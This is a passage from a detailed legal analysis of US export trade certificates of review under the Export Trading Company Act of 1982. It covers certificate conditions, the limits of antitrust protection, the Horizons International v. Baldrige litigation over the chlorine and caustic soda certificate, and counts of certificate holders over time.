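| Data on American sales | The association's secretary may circulate averages and trends | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Not on the list of information that members may exchange |

The almond and pecan certificates let members allocate whole countries among themselves but do not let the group tell a member how much to export. The almond group may not even solicit specific quantities from a member. The likely reason for these limits is that each crop supplies both the export and American markets. If members jointly fixed total exports, they would also fix how much was left for American buyers, which is the manipulation of domestic supply that the guidelines describe.

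The wood chip certificate comes closest to the American market. Export supply depends on how much wood the domestic market takes, so members may discuss overall domestic supply and demand, but not the price or quantity of any specific domestic sale. Each member may give those figures in confidence to the association's secretary, who calculates averages and trends and shares only these. Members may not intentionally disclose their costs, production, capacity, inventories, domestic orders or domestic business plans to other suppliers, unless the information is already public.

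Averages hide individual figures less well in a small group. If all five members report a price and the secretary circulates a simple average of $104 a ton, a member that charged $100 can work out that the other four charged more, $105 on average, though not what each one charged. The certificate does not set a minimum number of contributors, require the figures to be old before the secretary releases them, or require the secretary to be independent of the association.

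The pecan certificate is stricter about who handles the figures. The association must hire an independent third party to run its export council. For a joint bid that needs individual commitments, each participant tells the third party how much it will supply and what price it wants, without first consulting the others. The third party puts these into the bid and shows the participants only the combined figures, and the buyer does not see the individual figures either. Members may discuss prevailing prices in foreign markets directly with each other, but they learn about each other's completed export sales only in aggregated form, whereas the almond certificate lets members exchange past export prices.

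The almond certificate allows three exceptions to its ban on sharing domestic information. Members may share what is already public, what a buyer and seller need to tell each other to complete a real transaction, and what the Department of Agriculture's marketing order for almonds requires. Talks about export prices and quantities must relate to an actual or potential export sale, and only members with a genuine interest in that sale may take part. Participation is voluntary, and a member can leave at any time by written notice, though it must still honour contracts for specific export sales.

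Certificates can also regulate meetings. The Third Circuit noted that the chemical producers needed a lawyer present to keep a complete record whenever they discussed prices, sales or contracts. The almond certificate bars the public from meetings on export prices and the allocation of sales.

Some conditions exclude other companies. The wood chip association may refuse membership to foreign-owned or foreign-controlled firms, and firms outside the almond and pecan groups may sell to members but may not join their deliberations. These exclusions don't necessarily restrain a competitor's exports, since an excluded firm can still export on its own.

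A further condition protects American taxpayers, who can end up paying the jointly set price when the government finances the export, as in food aid. If the government bears more than half the cost, a certificate covers an agreement among competitors only when there is substantial competition from outside the group, unless the certificate explicitly says otherwise. Having at least three other qualified suppliers competing for the sale satisfies this requirement. The government can bear more than half the cost through a cheap loan as well as a grant. Officials treat the government as the main payer on a loan if the present value of the expected repayments is less than half the value of the sale. A group with fewer than three outside competitors can still ask for explicit coverage, but it must show that the arrangement would not harm the government.

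## What a certificate protects against and what it does not

Suppose the three chemical makers get their certificate and win the Brazilian order. A year later, an American detergent maker finds it is paying more for the same chemical and blames the export deal. Section 306 of the Act, reproduced in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 4016*, bars ordinary antitrust cases over certified conduct. It instead gives injured parties a weaker claim and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction.

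### The bar on antitrust actions

Section 306(a) bars criminal and civil antitrust actions against a certificate holder over conduct that is specified in the certificate, complies with its terms, and occurred while it was in effect.

For this purpose, Congress defined "antitrust laws" to include the main federal statutes, the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, and any state antitrust or unfair competition law. The Justice Department therefore cannot prosecute over the joint Brazilian price, a state attorney general cannot sue over it under state law, and the detergent maker cannot claim treble damages.

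The International Trade Administration's guidelines call the protection against government suits "virtual immunity" and say it can cover planning an export venture as well as operating it.

The certificate only has to be in effect "when the conduct occurred", so if it is later revoked, the firms are still protected for what they did before the revocation. The protection is less clear for long contracts. If the chemical makers sign a five-year supply agreement and lose their certificate in the third year, the Act has no rule on whether the remaining deliveries count as new conduct.

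The Act protects "a person to whom a certificate of review is issued" and does not mention members. Members get their protection from the certificates themselves and from the regulations, which cover every member the certificate names (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The International Trade Administration's model certificate for wood chip exporters covers the association, its members, and "its directors, officers, and employees acting on its behalf". The second "its" could refer to the association alone, which would leave out a sales manager who works for one of the members. Individuals can go to prison for price fixing, so an applicant would do well to ask for clearer wording.

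### The private claim that replaces treble damages

The regulations and the model certificate describe protection from "private treble damage actions", a phrase Commerce also used in a 2024 Federal Register notice. An exporter who reads only that phrase could miss that private parties can still sue for less than treble damages. Under section 306(b)(1), anyone injured by certified conduct can bring a civil action on the ground that the conduct does not meet the four standards in section 303(a).

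A successful plaintiff can get an injunction, actual damages, interest on those damages, and its legal costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee. According to the Third Circuit, the four standards completely replace the usual legal tests. This helps defendants in price-fixing cases, because under the per se rule a plaintiff only has to prove that competitors agreed on a price and that the agreement harmed the plaintiff. A plaintiff suing a certificate holder would have to show, for example, that the joint export price substantially lessened competition in the United States or unreasonably raised American prices.

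The court must also presume that conduct complying with the certificate meets the standards. The guidelines describe this presumption as rebuttable, but the Act does not state how much evidence a plaintiff needs to overcome it. The Third Circuit limited the presumption's effect by holding that judges owe the officials' decision no particular deference beyond it. The plaintiff can obtain documents and testimony from the firms, and the court decides on that evidence, which may differ entirely from what Commerce saw. A plaintiff might show, for instance, that the applicants misjudged how easily new producers could enter the market.

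Plaintiffs must sue within two years of having notice that the conduct fails the standards, and in any case within four years of the claim arising. If the detergent maker suffers its loss in January 2027 and learns of the failure that June, it must sue by June 2029. If it learns only in June 2030, it has until January 2031. Ordinary antitrust plaintiffs get four years, and courts often extend that period when the defendant has concealed the violation. The words "in any event" in section 306 probably rule out such an extension. Publishing a certificate probably doesn't start the two-year period, since it gives notice only that the certificate exists.

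In American courts, a winning defendant normally pays its own lawyers. Under section 306(b)(4), the plaintiff must pay them if the court finds that the conduct complies with the standards. A defendant that wins because the plaintiff sued too late or could not prove any loss has not obtained that finding, so it would seem to have no right to its costs. The Third Circuit summarised the provision more broadly, as making a losing plaintiff liable for costs.

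Foreign buyers may have no claim. Only a "person" can sue under section 306(b)(1), and the definition of "person" that keeps foreign companies from applying for certificates applies throughout Title III. On a literal reading, the Brazilian buyer could not bring this claim, and section 306(a) would bar an ordinary antitrust claim. The same definition includes state and local governments, so a state that bought the chemical for its water plants could apparently sue for its own loss, even though it could not enforce its antitrust laws.

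### The Attorney General's injunction

While a certificate is in force, the federal government can bring only one kind of antitrust suit. Under section 306(b)(5), the Attorney General can ask a court to stop "conduct threatening clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". The suit cannot lead to damages, fines or prison.

The Third Circuit thought this power "apparently" reaches conduct that complies with a certificate, because a certificate does not protect other conduct. It also inferred that the Attorney General can concur in a certificate and later sue to stop some of the activities it authorises. As with private suits, a court hearing such a suit would probably decide it on new evidence.

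The Act does not define the national interest, and the Third Circuit left open whether the four standards define it. Suppose a certified group exports so much of a drug ingredient that American hospitals run short, while competition among its producers is unharmed. Officials could not have refused the certificate on that ground. If the national interest is broader than competition, the Attorney General could sue to stop the exports. But the suit has to proceed under section 15 of the Clayton Act, which authorises courts to restrain antitrust violations, and a judge could conclude that section 15 does not cover a shortage without any loss of competition.

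On the narrower reading, the power adds mainly speed, since an injunction could take effect sooner than a revocation. The words "irreparable harm" fit such an emergency power. Even on this reading, a holder could not rule out an injunction against conduct that both departments had approved.

### What a suit is worth with and without a certificate

In a hypothetical example of how much the private protections matter, the detergent maker has lost $10 million and each side would spend $3 million on the case. The detergent maker's chance of winning is 30 percent without a certificate, and the presumption lowers it to 15 percent with one. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much the presumption reduces a plaintiff's chances. The example leaves out interest and assumes that whenever the detergent maker loses, the court also finds that the conduct complied with the standards.

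In both cases the defendants pay the plaintiff's costs if the plaintiff wins. If it loses without a certificate, the plaintiff is out its own $3 million. If it loses against a certificate holder, it pays both sides' costs, or $6 million. The expected values are:

- Without a certificate: 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 3 = $6.9 million
- With a certificate: 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 6 = −$3.6 million

The certificate turns a suit well worth bringing into one that loses the plaintiff money on average. The table shows the effect of the three changes separately and in combination.

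| Changes in force | Chance of winning | Award | Cost of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $30m | $3m | $6.9m |
| Single damages | 30% | $10m | $3m | $0.9m |
| Presumption | 15% | $30m | $3m | $1.95m |
| Fee-shifting | 30% | $30m | $6m | $4.8m |
| Single damages and presumption | 15% | $10m | $3m | −$1.05m |
| Single damages and fee-shifting | 30% | $10m | $6m | −$1.2m |
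| Presumption and fee-shifting | 15% | $30m | $6m | −$0.6m |
| All three | 15% | $10m | $6m | −$3.6m |

Of the three changes, single damages reduce the value of the suit the most. On their own they lower it by $6 million, compared with $4.95 million for the presumption and $2.1 million for fee-shifting. They also have the largest effect when all three changes apply. Restoring treble damages would then raise the plaintiff's expected value by $3 million, compared with $2.55 million for restoring the old cost rule and $2.4 million for removing the presumption. Any two of the changes make the suit unprofitable, though no single one does.

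The result does not depend on the guess about the presumption. Without a certificate, the plaintiff breaks even with a 9 percent chance of winning, because 3 / (30 + 3) = 0.09. With a certificate's single damages and fee-shifting, it needs a 37.5 percent chance, because 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.375. A plaintiff with a 30 percent chance would therefore not sue, even if the presumption had no effect. A plaintiff with an even chance would still sue, for an expected gain of $2 million.

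The assumption about costs makes little difference either. If half of the plaintiff's defeats came on other grounds, such as late filing, and the defendants had to pay their own lawyers in those cases, the suit would be worth −$2.3 million.

A certificate also improves the defendants' position. Without one, they pay $3 million in legal fees win or lose and another $33 million if they lose, for an expected cost of $12.9 million. With one, they pay nothing if they win and $16 million if they lose, for an expected cost of $2.4 million. They also have less reason to settle, because a threat to bring a suit that would lose money on average is not very credible.

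A rival exporter, however, may want an injunction to break up the venture, which could be worth more to it than damages. The example therefore understates competitors' incentive to sue, though it probably describes customers' incentive fairly well.

### Where the protection stops

Conduct outside the certificate has no protection. If the chemical makers discuss American prices over dinner after setting the Brazilian price, they face prosecution and treble damages for that conversation. The Act applies to each item of conduct separately, so the export price would not automatically lose its protection. But a plaintiff could argue that the firms had used the domestic figures to set the export price, and that the price-setting therefore no longer complied with a condition against exchanging those figures.

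Plaintiffs have good reason to argue that the defendants broke their certificate's terms, because that claim carries treble damages and neither the presumption nor the rule that makes the plaintiff pay the defendants' costs applies to it. On the figures in the example, a 10 percent chance of proving the claim would make a suit worthwhile. Abbott, the Justice Department lawyer who criticised the Act in 1982, pointed out that private parties and the government can sue on this basis. The holder may win, but it has to show in court that its certificate applies.

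A certificate also does not protect firms it does not name, even if they take part in certified conduct. A fourth chemical maker that joined the Brazilian bid without becoming a member could face a treble-damages suit over an agreement for which its partners were immune. Participants in an antitrust conspiracy are normally liable for the whole loss it causes, so the outsider could have to pay for harm that its partners also caused. A foreign company may be exposed even if the certificate names it. The Act protects only a "person" to whom Commerce issues a certificate, so a foreign member depends on the courts accepting the agencies' view that membership is enough.

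Fraud removes protection retroactively. If one chemical maker falsified its American sales figures to make the market look less concentrated, all three could face treble damages for years of past cooperation. The Act makes no exception for members that did not know about the fraud. Only the conduct that the fraud concerned loses protection, so other parts of the certificate may survive.

A certificate has no effect on foreign competition law. *Jurisdiction Over Export Conduct*, a casebook chapter by law professor Waller, notes that the protection covers only legal action in American courts. In 1983 Garvey warned that limiting production and raising prices could expose American exporters to enforcement in Europe. He quoted West Germany's competition statute, which applied to any restraint with effects there, even if the firms had acted elsewhere.

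Brazil could likewise treat the chemical makers' joint price as a cartel. Certification may increase the legal risk abroad, since Commerce publishes the firms' names and a summary of their plans. The buyers most likely to pay more because of a joint export price are abroad, where the American standards do not protect them but foreign law applies.

Other American laws still apply. The model certificate includes a disclaimer that it is not an opinion on whether the business plan is legal under them, except as provided in the Act. A certificate would not excuse a breach of contract or a violation of export controls. When Commerce certified four producers of chlorine and caustic soda, its staff took the view that an existing antitrust decree against a member would override the certificate if the two conflicted.

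### Too thin, or a needed check?

Abbott considered the protection "very limited" and thought certificate holders would face greater antitrust exposure than other companies. His best argument was that the third standard exposes holders to private suits. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, but the 1982 Act lets a holder's competitors sue over similar conduct. Garvey also feared that the provision might invite substantial private litigation, because the FTC Act's ban is vague and covers conduct that merely tends towards an antitrust violation.

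The new claim may have been an accident of compromise between the House and Senate. Ryan (1983), in *The Export Trading Company Act of 1982*, traces the suit for single damages to the House bill, which would have required plaintiffs to prove an antitrust violation. The separate list of standards came from the Senate bill. Once Congress combined the two, private parties could enforce every standard on the list, including one that only the FTC could previously enforce.

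The agencies have tried to contain the problem by reading the third standard narrowly, but courts do not have to follow them.

Ryan, a partner in a Chicago law firm, tried to dispel the idea that certification increases a firm's antitrust exposure. He seems to be right for most firms with a real antitrust risk. Abbott called the award of costs to successful defendants the only clearly positive clause and gave no credit for the change from treble to single damages, which has the largest effect in the example. A competitor that brought the new claim would also face the presumption and the risk of paying both sides' costs. With $10 million at stake, it would need a better than one-in-three chance of winning to justify suing.

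Abbott's argument is stronger for firms whose exports have no effect on American markets or on other American exporters. The FTAIA already excludes their conduct from the Sherman Act, so a certificate gives them little extra protection and exposes them to a claim they would not otherwise face. This reasoning may or may not explain the low number of applications.

The case for keeping a private claim is that a certificate is based on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, revocation can stop the harm but compensates nobody. An injured party can sue Commerce to set a certificate aside, but only within 30 days of the decision, when there may be no harm yet. Without section 306(b)(1), American customers would bear the whole loss from an official mistake that had profited the exporters.

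This argument justifies the claim in principle, but the claim may be too weak in practice. The guidelines present the protections as a way to deter "lawsuits of dubious merit", but in the example the protections also deter a suit with a 30 percent chance of success. With the example's chances and costs, a certificate raises the smallest loss worth suing over from about $2.3 million to $34 million. A customer that lost $3 million would have a suit worth $0.6 million without a certificate and −$4.65 million with one. If twelve such customers sued together and kept their joint costs to $3 million, their suit would still be worth only $0.3 million.

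## The court challenge to the chlorine and caustic soda certificate

Someone who objects to a certificate can challenge it before the exporters cause any injury. Section 305 of the Act lets any "person aggrieved" sue Commerce within 30 days of its decision and ask a federal district court to set the certificate aside. Two chemical traders sued in February 1985, in *Horizons International v. Baldrige*. The trial judge, Katz, cancelled the certificate, and a year later the Third Circuit reversed him. The main dispute was whether the traders could use evidence that Commerce had never seen.

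### Four producers and two traders

The certificate belonged to Chlor/Alkali Producers International, a joint venture of B.F. Goodrich, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Occidental Chemical and Vulcan Materials. Commerce considered the certificate "especially important" because it was a significant use of the Act by major companies. The traders objected that Congress had intended the Act for small and medium-sized exporters. Katz found some support for this objection in the legislative history, but the Act itself lets "any applicant" qualify.

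Running an electric current through salt water produces about 1.1 tons of caustic soda for every ton of chlorine. Chlorine is toxic, corrosive and hard to store, so plants run at the rate their chlorine customers need and often end up with more caustic soda than they can sell. The four producers wanted the venture to act as their exclusive agent for the output they set aside for export. The venture would set export prices and quantities, divide foreign markets among the members and refuse to sell to foreign competitors.

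Commerce treated the application as submitted on November 1, 1984. The venture asked for expedited review because it wanted to bid for supply contracts in Australia and expected a new Saudi plant to start competing by the spring. Commerce was willing, but the Justice Department found that it could not finish in time, and the venture withdrew the request. The public notice appeared on November 15 and invited comments until December 3, but nobody submitted any.

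Commerce issued the certificate on January 25, 1985, the 85th day. Justice had sent no written view, which the regulations treated as concurrence.

Horizons International, a California company, bought and resold both chemicals, and its sales had never exceeded $20 million a year. Kenchem, a Pennsylvania company, advised traders, including Horizons. The two companies sued on February 22, two days before the deadline. They alleged that the four producers already belonged to a conspiracy that fixed American prices and boycotted traders who undercut them, and that the certificate would make the conspiracy easier to run. They also feared that the venture could shut them out of exporting.

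### What Commerce's staff concluded

Commerce's staff studied the application, interviewed other companies in the industry and calculated how concentration would change if the four producers merged. The figures below come from the two court opinions.

| | Caustic soda | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sales, 1983 | $1,690 million | $1,009 million |
| Exports, 1983 | $144 million | $12 million |
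| The four producers' combined market share | 14% | 11% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) | 1,923 | 2,248 |
| Increase if the four merged | 140 | 93 |

Both markets were highly concentrated under the Justice Department's 1984 merger guidelines, with indexes above 1,800 points, and both increases were large enough to make a challenge to a merger likely. The department would challenge all but extraordinary mergers if the index was "substantially" above 1,800 and the increase was more than 100. Neither market met both conditions, because caustic soda's index was only a little above 1,800 and chlorine's increase fell just short of 100.

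The staff saw a "strong potential for oligopolistic problems", meaning a few large sellers might keep prices high together. They recommended the certificate anyway, mainly because the venture's share was small. Treated as one firm, the four members had 14% of the caustic soda market and 11% of the chlorine market. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares, they would account for 14² = 196 of more than 1,900 points in caustic soda and 11² = 121 of more than 2,200 in chlorine. Most of the concentration came from producers outside the venture, so the four probably could not have raised American prices without help from their larger rivals.

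The staff also noted that the customers were large, sophisticated buyers. Members had committed up to 70 percent of their output to domestic use, so no member could easily fill a large export order alone. This suggested that the venture had a genuine export purpose.

However, antitrust court decrees from 1951 and 1967 restricted several producers, including Hooker Chemical, which later became part of Occidental. The 1951 decree came out of the 1949 case against the alkali exporters' association. The staff concluded that neither decree prohibited the activities in the application.

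Commerce imposed strict conditions on the certificate. Members could not discuss domestic prices or output, and a lawyer had to attend their talks on prices and sales. The venture could not add a member unless Commerce amended the certificate. The agencies also refused to let the venture buy from non-members. According to the Third Circuit, the certificate contained virtually every type of restriction mentioned in the agencies' guidelines.

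### Why the trial judge cancelled the certificate

The government wanted the court to look only at the record Commerce had compiled, but in April 1985 Katz gave the traders 60 days of discovery, in which a party to a lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from others. He relied on a sentence in the conference report on the 1982 Act, which said the administrative record would "normally" be adequate. He took this to mean that the record would sometimes be inadequate, and he wanted to see the traders' evidence before deciding whether it was inadequate here.

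The evidence was suggestive but uneven. A former marketing manager at Stauffer Chemical, which was not part of the venture, described conversations among competitors that could well have served to fix prices, but he did not name any of the four as taking part. The president of a California trading company testified that he and Kaiser's marketing manager had discussed prices to arrange bids to Procter & Gamble, but Kaiser's manager denied it. Kenchem's president described a deal in which Goodrich sold caustic soda to the chemical company ICI for export to Australia, and the traders argued that the deal stabilised prices and divided world markets. Some of these witnesses were traders, who had an interest in weakening the producers.

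The traders also hired an economist, Hamilton, who thought the staff had defined the market too narrowly by centring their calculations on the Gulf region, where all four companies had plants. (The Third Circuit describes the caustic soda market as the central United States.) Hamilton considered the market nationwide and expected a national calculation to show a larger share for the venture and a higher index. He also stressed that demand for the two chemicals responded little to price and that producers could easily retaliate against anyone who undercut them, both of which help a cartel survive.

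On January 3, 1986, Katz vacated the certificate and sent the matter back to Commerce and Justice. He ordered officials to consider whether conspiracies in the industry were continuing, whether the members were involved, and whether the venture would probably use the certificate as cover. He accepted that the short deadlines explained why officials had not looked into these matters before, but held that ignoring them now would be arbitrary. He did not find that the four had colluded, and he declined to decide whether they qualified for a certificate.

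He also found Commerce's record inadequate, even without the new evidence. Chlorine exports were about 1 percent of sales, and the venture had told officials it did not expect to export any. He thought officials should have asked whether including chlorine was a sham that gave the members a reason to discuss a product they sold almost entirely at home.

Katz also objected to the staff's reasoning that the four producers could not set American prices without "some form of coordination with other U.S. producers". He replied that producers in this industry had coordinated before. In his view, officials had considered only whether the old decrees legally barred the certificate, and had not asked what the decrees implied about the risk of future collusion.

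### Why the Third Circuit reversed

The traders argued that the producers could not appeal yet, because the agencies still had to reconsider the certificate. On January 28, 1987, the Third Circuit rejected that argument and reversed the judge's decision. The judge's order was final enough to appeal because it took away a right the venture already held. A holder that loses its certificate in court can therefore appeal without waiting for Commerce to review it again.

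The traders argued that they were entitled to a full trial because section 305 lets a court set aside a decision that is "erroneous". The Third Circuit answered that the same section also covers applicants whom Commerce has turned down. If a court could retry those cases from the beginning, judges would end up granting antitrust exemptions themselves, and the Constitution might not allow them to do a licensing agency's job.

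The court concluded that the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions apply. A judge looks at the record the agency had when it decided and sets the decision aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or contrary to law. Officials must have considered the relevant factors and given reasons that the record supports, but their decision need not be the best one.

A court may require officials to testify about their reasoning if the record does not reveal it. The Third Circuit saw no need for testimony here, because the staff's memoranda set out the economic reasoning clearly. A court can normally send a case back for more investigation if the record is inadequate, but here it could not tell Commerce to consider evidence that the traders had gathered after the decision. Congress had made Commerce and Justice responsible for collecting the facts and had given them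 a short deadline, which a judge would defeat by requiring them to consider an entirely different record.

The appeal court then found the staff's reasoning careful and well supported. It agreed with Katz that two procedural flaws did not invalidate the certificate. First, the notice appeared 14 days after submission, although the Act calls for publication within 10. Commerce had, however, delivered it to the Federal Register on the eighth day. Second, the comment period lasted 18 days instead of the 20 set by the regulations.

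The two courts also disagreed about whether the traders could sue the Attorney General. Katz had kept the Attorney General in the case because Commerce cannot issue a certificate without the Justice Department's concurrence. The Third Circuit held that an objector needs to sue only the Secretary of Commerce, since a ruling against the Secretary is enough to remove the certificate. It also worried that a judgment binding the Attorney General could complicate a later suit to stop certified conduct in the national interest. It left open whether a rejected applicant can sue the Attorney General. The argument for allowing that would be stronger if Justice had blocked a certificate that Commerce wanted to issue, because the applicant's real dispute would be with Justice.

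### Certainty and evidence of collusion

The rule against new evidence is sensible because, without it, a competitor could stay silent during the comment period, wait until the exporters had signed contracts, and then use its best evidence to get the certificate overturned.

The argument from the deadline is weaker. The Third Circuit noted that the 90-day period pauses when officials ask the applicant for more information. The deadline stayed at January 30, which suggests that officials never paused the period, and Commerce decided five days before the deadline. Officials had enough time to ask the four companies about their contacts with competitors.

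Katz also had the better argument about the industry's history. The agencies' guidelines list past coordination of American prices among the features to examine in a concentrated market. The appeal court replied that Commerce had considered the decrees, and that they applied only to the United States and exempted export associations. That explains why the decrees did not prohibit the venture, but it does not show that companies with a record of fixing American prices would refrain from doing so again. The decrees were 18 and 34 years old by 1985, so the staff might reasonably have given them little weight, but neither opinion reports that the staff gave this reason.

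The Third Circuit pointed out that Occidental was already exporting chlorine and that Vulcan hoped to start. The Act covers exports that a firm "proposes" to make, so these facts were probably enough under such a lenient test. But the court also cited a Commerce publication, the *1986 U.S. Industrial Outlook*, which showed that chlorine exports had risen in 1985. Officials could not have seen that figure when they issued the certificate in January 1985. The court had just held that judges must keep to the agency's record, but it went outside that record in the government's favour.

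Evidence of collusion can still support a suit against the exporters or lead officials to revoke the certificate. But the appeal court's rule makes such evidence hard for outsiders to use before any harm has occurred, because it will nearly always arrive too late. A commenter has about 20 days, sees only a summary of the plan, and cannot compel anyone to testify. The traders obtained much of their evidence through discovery, which became available only after they sued. Hamilton based his critique partly on the administrative record, which he could not have read while Commerce was still compiling it.

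The traders could have put more into the record in time, however. Kenchem's president could have written a short letter about what he had already seen in the industry, and a court could then have asked whether Commerce had dealt with it. Anyone who suspects that applicants are colluding therefore has good reason to comment, even without proof.

The ruling protects certificate holders fairly well against suits like this one. An objector must show that the decision was unreasonable, using a record that officials and the applicant largely created. If no one sues within the 30 days, outsiders can no longer ask a court to set aside the original decision.

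The four producers spent almost two years in litigation over their certificate, which a court order cancelled for nearly 13 months of that time. Neither opinion addresses whether exports made during those months had any protection. The International Trade Administration tells exporters that certificates let them cooperate "without fear of antitrust liability", which is too strong a claim given what happened to these four.

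Whether the certificate was also right on the merits depended almost entirely on how thoroughly officials had investigated. The Third Circuit described the Attorney General's part in the decision as "de minimis", so its confidence in the process rested on the staff of the Commerce Department, which promotes exports.

### What Loper Bright changes

For forty years, under the doctrine from the *Chevron* case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still consider the agency's view.

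This could affect several of the agencies' readings of the 1982 Act, such as their lenient version of the resale standard and their rule that Justice's silence counts as concurrence. The Third Circuit applied the silence rule to the chlorine and caustic soda certificate without asking whether the Act permits it, and neither opinion records an objection from the traders. A court deciding either question today would owe the agencies no deference on the Act's meaning.

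*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review findings of fact. Judges still defer to reasonable findings about how large a market is, whether a venture has the power to raise prices, and whether its members are likely to collude. The Supreme Court also recognised that Congress can give agencies room for judgment through words such as "reasonable". Officials may therefore keep some freedom in deciding whether a plan would "unreasonably" raise American prices.

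The decision probably would not have changed the outcome for the traders, whose case depended mainly on facts and on which evidence the court could consider. It might help a future objector who argues that the agencies misread the Act, or an applicant that Commerce turned down after reading the Act too strictly. Other federal appeals courts are free to disagree with the Third Circuit about the use of new evidence, since its rulings bind only the courts in its region.

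### Other lawsuits

A search found no other suit against Commerce under section 305 and no decision on a claim against a certificate holder under section 306(b). One online edition of the U.S. Code links only two cases to the section that authorises certificates, *Horizons* and a California dispute about rice. Both sources could have missed suits that settled early or ended without a published opinion.

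In *Amarel v. Connell* (1988), a California Court of Appeal case, independent rice growers accused large cooperatives and a trading company of driving them out of the market, partly by selling rice to South Korea below cost. The defendants argued that the 1982 Act and the FTAIA showed that Congress wanted federal law alone to govern foreign commerce. The court disagreed and let the growers pursue their claims under state law. The opinion's account of the facts mentions no certificate. For exporters without one, the decision means that the Act's existence is no defence against state antitrust claims.

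The closest comparison is *International Raw Materials v. Stauffer Chemical* (1989), in which exporters relied on the older Webb-Pomerene exemption. The operator of a shipping terminal in Washington State accused members of an association of soda ash producers of fixing the rates they paid for loading their exports. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that negotiating those rates jointly was part of export trade and therefore exempt. It added that proof of price fixing in the domestic soda ash market would not have changed this result.

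The association obtained that ruling 19 months after the operator sued. Until then, its members could not be sure that the exemption covered what they had done. A certificate that listed joint negotiation of loading rates would have reduced what the operator could claim, but the members would still have had to defend themselves in court.

No court appears to have tested how well a certificate protects its holder in such a suit. According to an archived International Trade Administration description, a plaintiff must show either that the agencies made a mistake or that circumstances have changed since they issued the certificate. A judge would not have to accept the agency's reading of the presumption of lawfulness. The lack of cases could mean that the presumption and the risk of paying both sides' costs deter plaintiffs, or that certified exports seldom hurt anyone in the United States.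 It could also be chance, since so few certificates are in force.

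## How many certificates exist and who holds them

Commerce issued the first certificates on October 25, 1983, a year after the Act became law. Two years later there were 57 holders, and no published count since has been much above 80. But the number of firms that share the protection as members has grown from a few hundred to several thousand.

### Counts of holders and members

The earliest figure is 57 holders in October 1985, from *Export Promotion* (1986), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's testimony *Implementation of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1986) gave a figure of 61 for March 1986. Mendelowitz (1986), a GAO official, put the number at 62 in testimony that June under the same title.

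The next available counts date from 2005, when the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review antitrust law, was considering whether the programme should continue. The Joint Export Trade Alliance, a coalition of exporters that wanted to keep the programme, counted 79 holders in *Immunities and Exemptions* (2005). John Sullivan, Commerce's general counsel, put the number at "roughly 80" in the Commission's *Public Hearing* (2005). The figure of 69 comes from a 2024 filing, the International Trade Administration's *Application for an Export Trade Certificate of Review*.

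| Date | Holders | Other firms covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | 57 | 230 |
| March 1986 | 61 | Not given |
| June 1986 | 62 | About 263 |
| July 2005 | 79 | More than 5,000, including holders |
| December 2005 | Roughly 80 | 3,000 or 5,000 |
| 2024 | 69 | Not given |

The figures from the 1980s include every organisation that had received a certificate, while the later ones include only current holders. There appears to be no official count for the 1990s, so the number could have peaked in that decade without the peak appearing in these figures.

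The membership figures are much less reliable. Sullivan told the Commission in person that certificates covered about 3,000 companies, but his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of John J. Sullivan* (2005), gives 5,000. Commerce's current web page, the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company*, gives a total to date of "more than 2000 companies", which is oddly low because it should include every company covered in 2005. Even if the lower 2005 figure is right, the average certificate covered about 38 companies that year, compared with about four besides the holder in 1986.

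In 2005 Commerce kept an updated list of holders on its website. The current page has no such list, and Commerce does not seem to have published a count for 2025 or 2026. Anyone who wants a list of today's holders has to compile it from Federal Register notices.

### New certificates, amendments and turnover

Most of the programme's paperwork concerns existing certificates. Jeffrey Anspacher, who ran the programme in 2005, told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that Commerce averaged six or seven new certificates and close to 20 amendments a year.

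An amendment can be very small. In July 2025 Northwest Fruit Exporters, which had 71 members, applied to add sweet cherries to the entry for one apple grower, according to PRIA's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales* (2025). The application's number, 84-36A12, appears to mark the thirty-sixth amendment to the twelfth application of 1984. The International Trade Administration used 84-16A12 for the same association in December 2005, which suggests about one amendment a year since then.

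Counting Federal Register notices would overstate the number of certificates. The International Trade Administration's *Federal Register Notices 2003* lists 25 notices for 15 organisations, and its *Federal Register Notices 2008* lists 23 for 13. Many names appear twice, about three months apart, which fits an application followed by a decision after 90 days.

The number of holders has stayed fairly steady despite a lot of turnover. If Commerce had issued six or seven new certificates a year from mid-1986 to the end of 2005, it would have added about 127 to the first 62. Only about 80 were in force by then, so more than 100 would have lapsed, been surrendered or been revoked. At half that rate of issue, about 45 would have ended. Sullivan confirmed that there had been "a number of revocations" and gave failure to file an annual report as an example of the grounds.

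Denials do little to explain the low totals. GAO found that Commerce had not denied any application by September 1985, although applicants had withdrawn many and Commerce had returned others as incomplete. Twenty years later, Sullivan described much the same pattern, in which applicants facing a denial usually withdrew.

In a 2024 filing, Commerce expected about nine applications a year but did not separate new certificates from amendments. If the nine include both, the volume has fallen by about two-thirds since 2005. If all nine are for new certificates, applications for new certificates have risen slightly, which would be surprising because the number of holders fell.

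Application numbers also suggest that new applications have become rare. A Colombian rice quota application has the number 12-00005, apparently making it the fifth new application of 2012. The pecan shellers' certificate, issued in late October 2019, has the number 19-00001, so it came from the first new application of that year if Commerce numbers them in order.

### Who uses the certificates

According to Mendelowitz, 33 of the 62 certificate holders in June 1986 produced at least some of what they exported or had members that did, and the other 29 were middlemen that provided export services to unrelated firms. Of the 62 certificates, 28 mainly concerned agreements among competitors, 32 concerned agreements with suppliers or foreign distributors, and two raised no antitrust issue.

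GAO gives the example of Gate Group U.S.A., which sold other companies' graphic arts equipment abroad. Its certificate let a supplier promise to sell in certain countries only through Gate. The agreements among competitors often came from existing groups. Four Webb-Pomerene associations, which exported cherries, wood chips, soda ash and textile machinery, obtained certificates in the first two years. So did exporters of catfish and rice, and an association of duty-free shops along the Mexican border.

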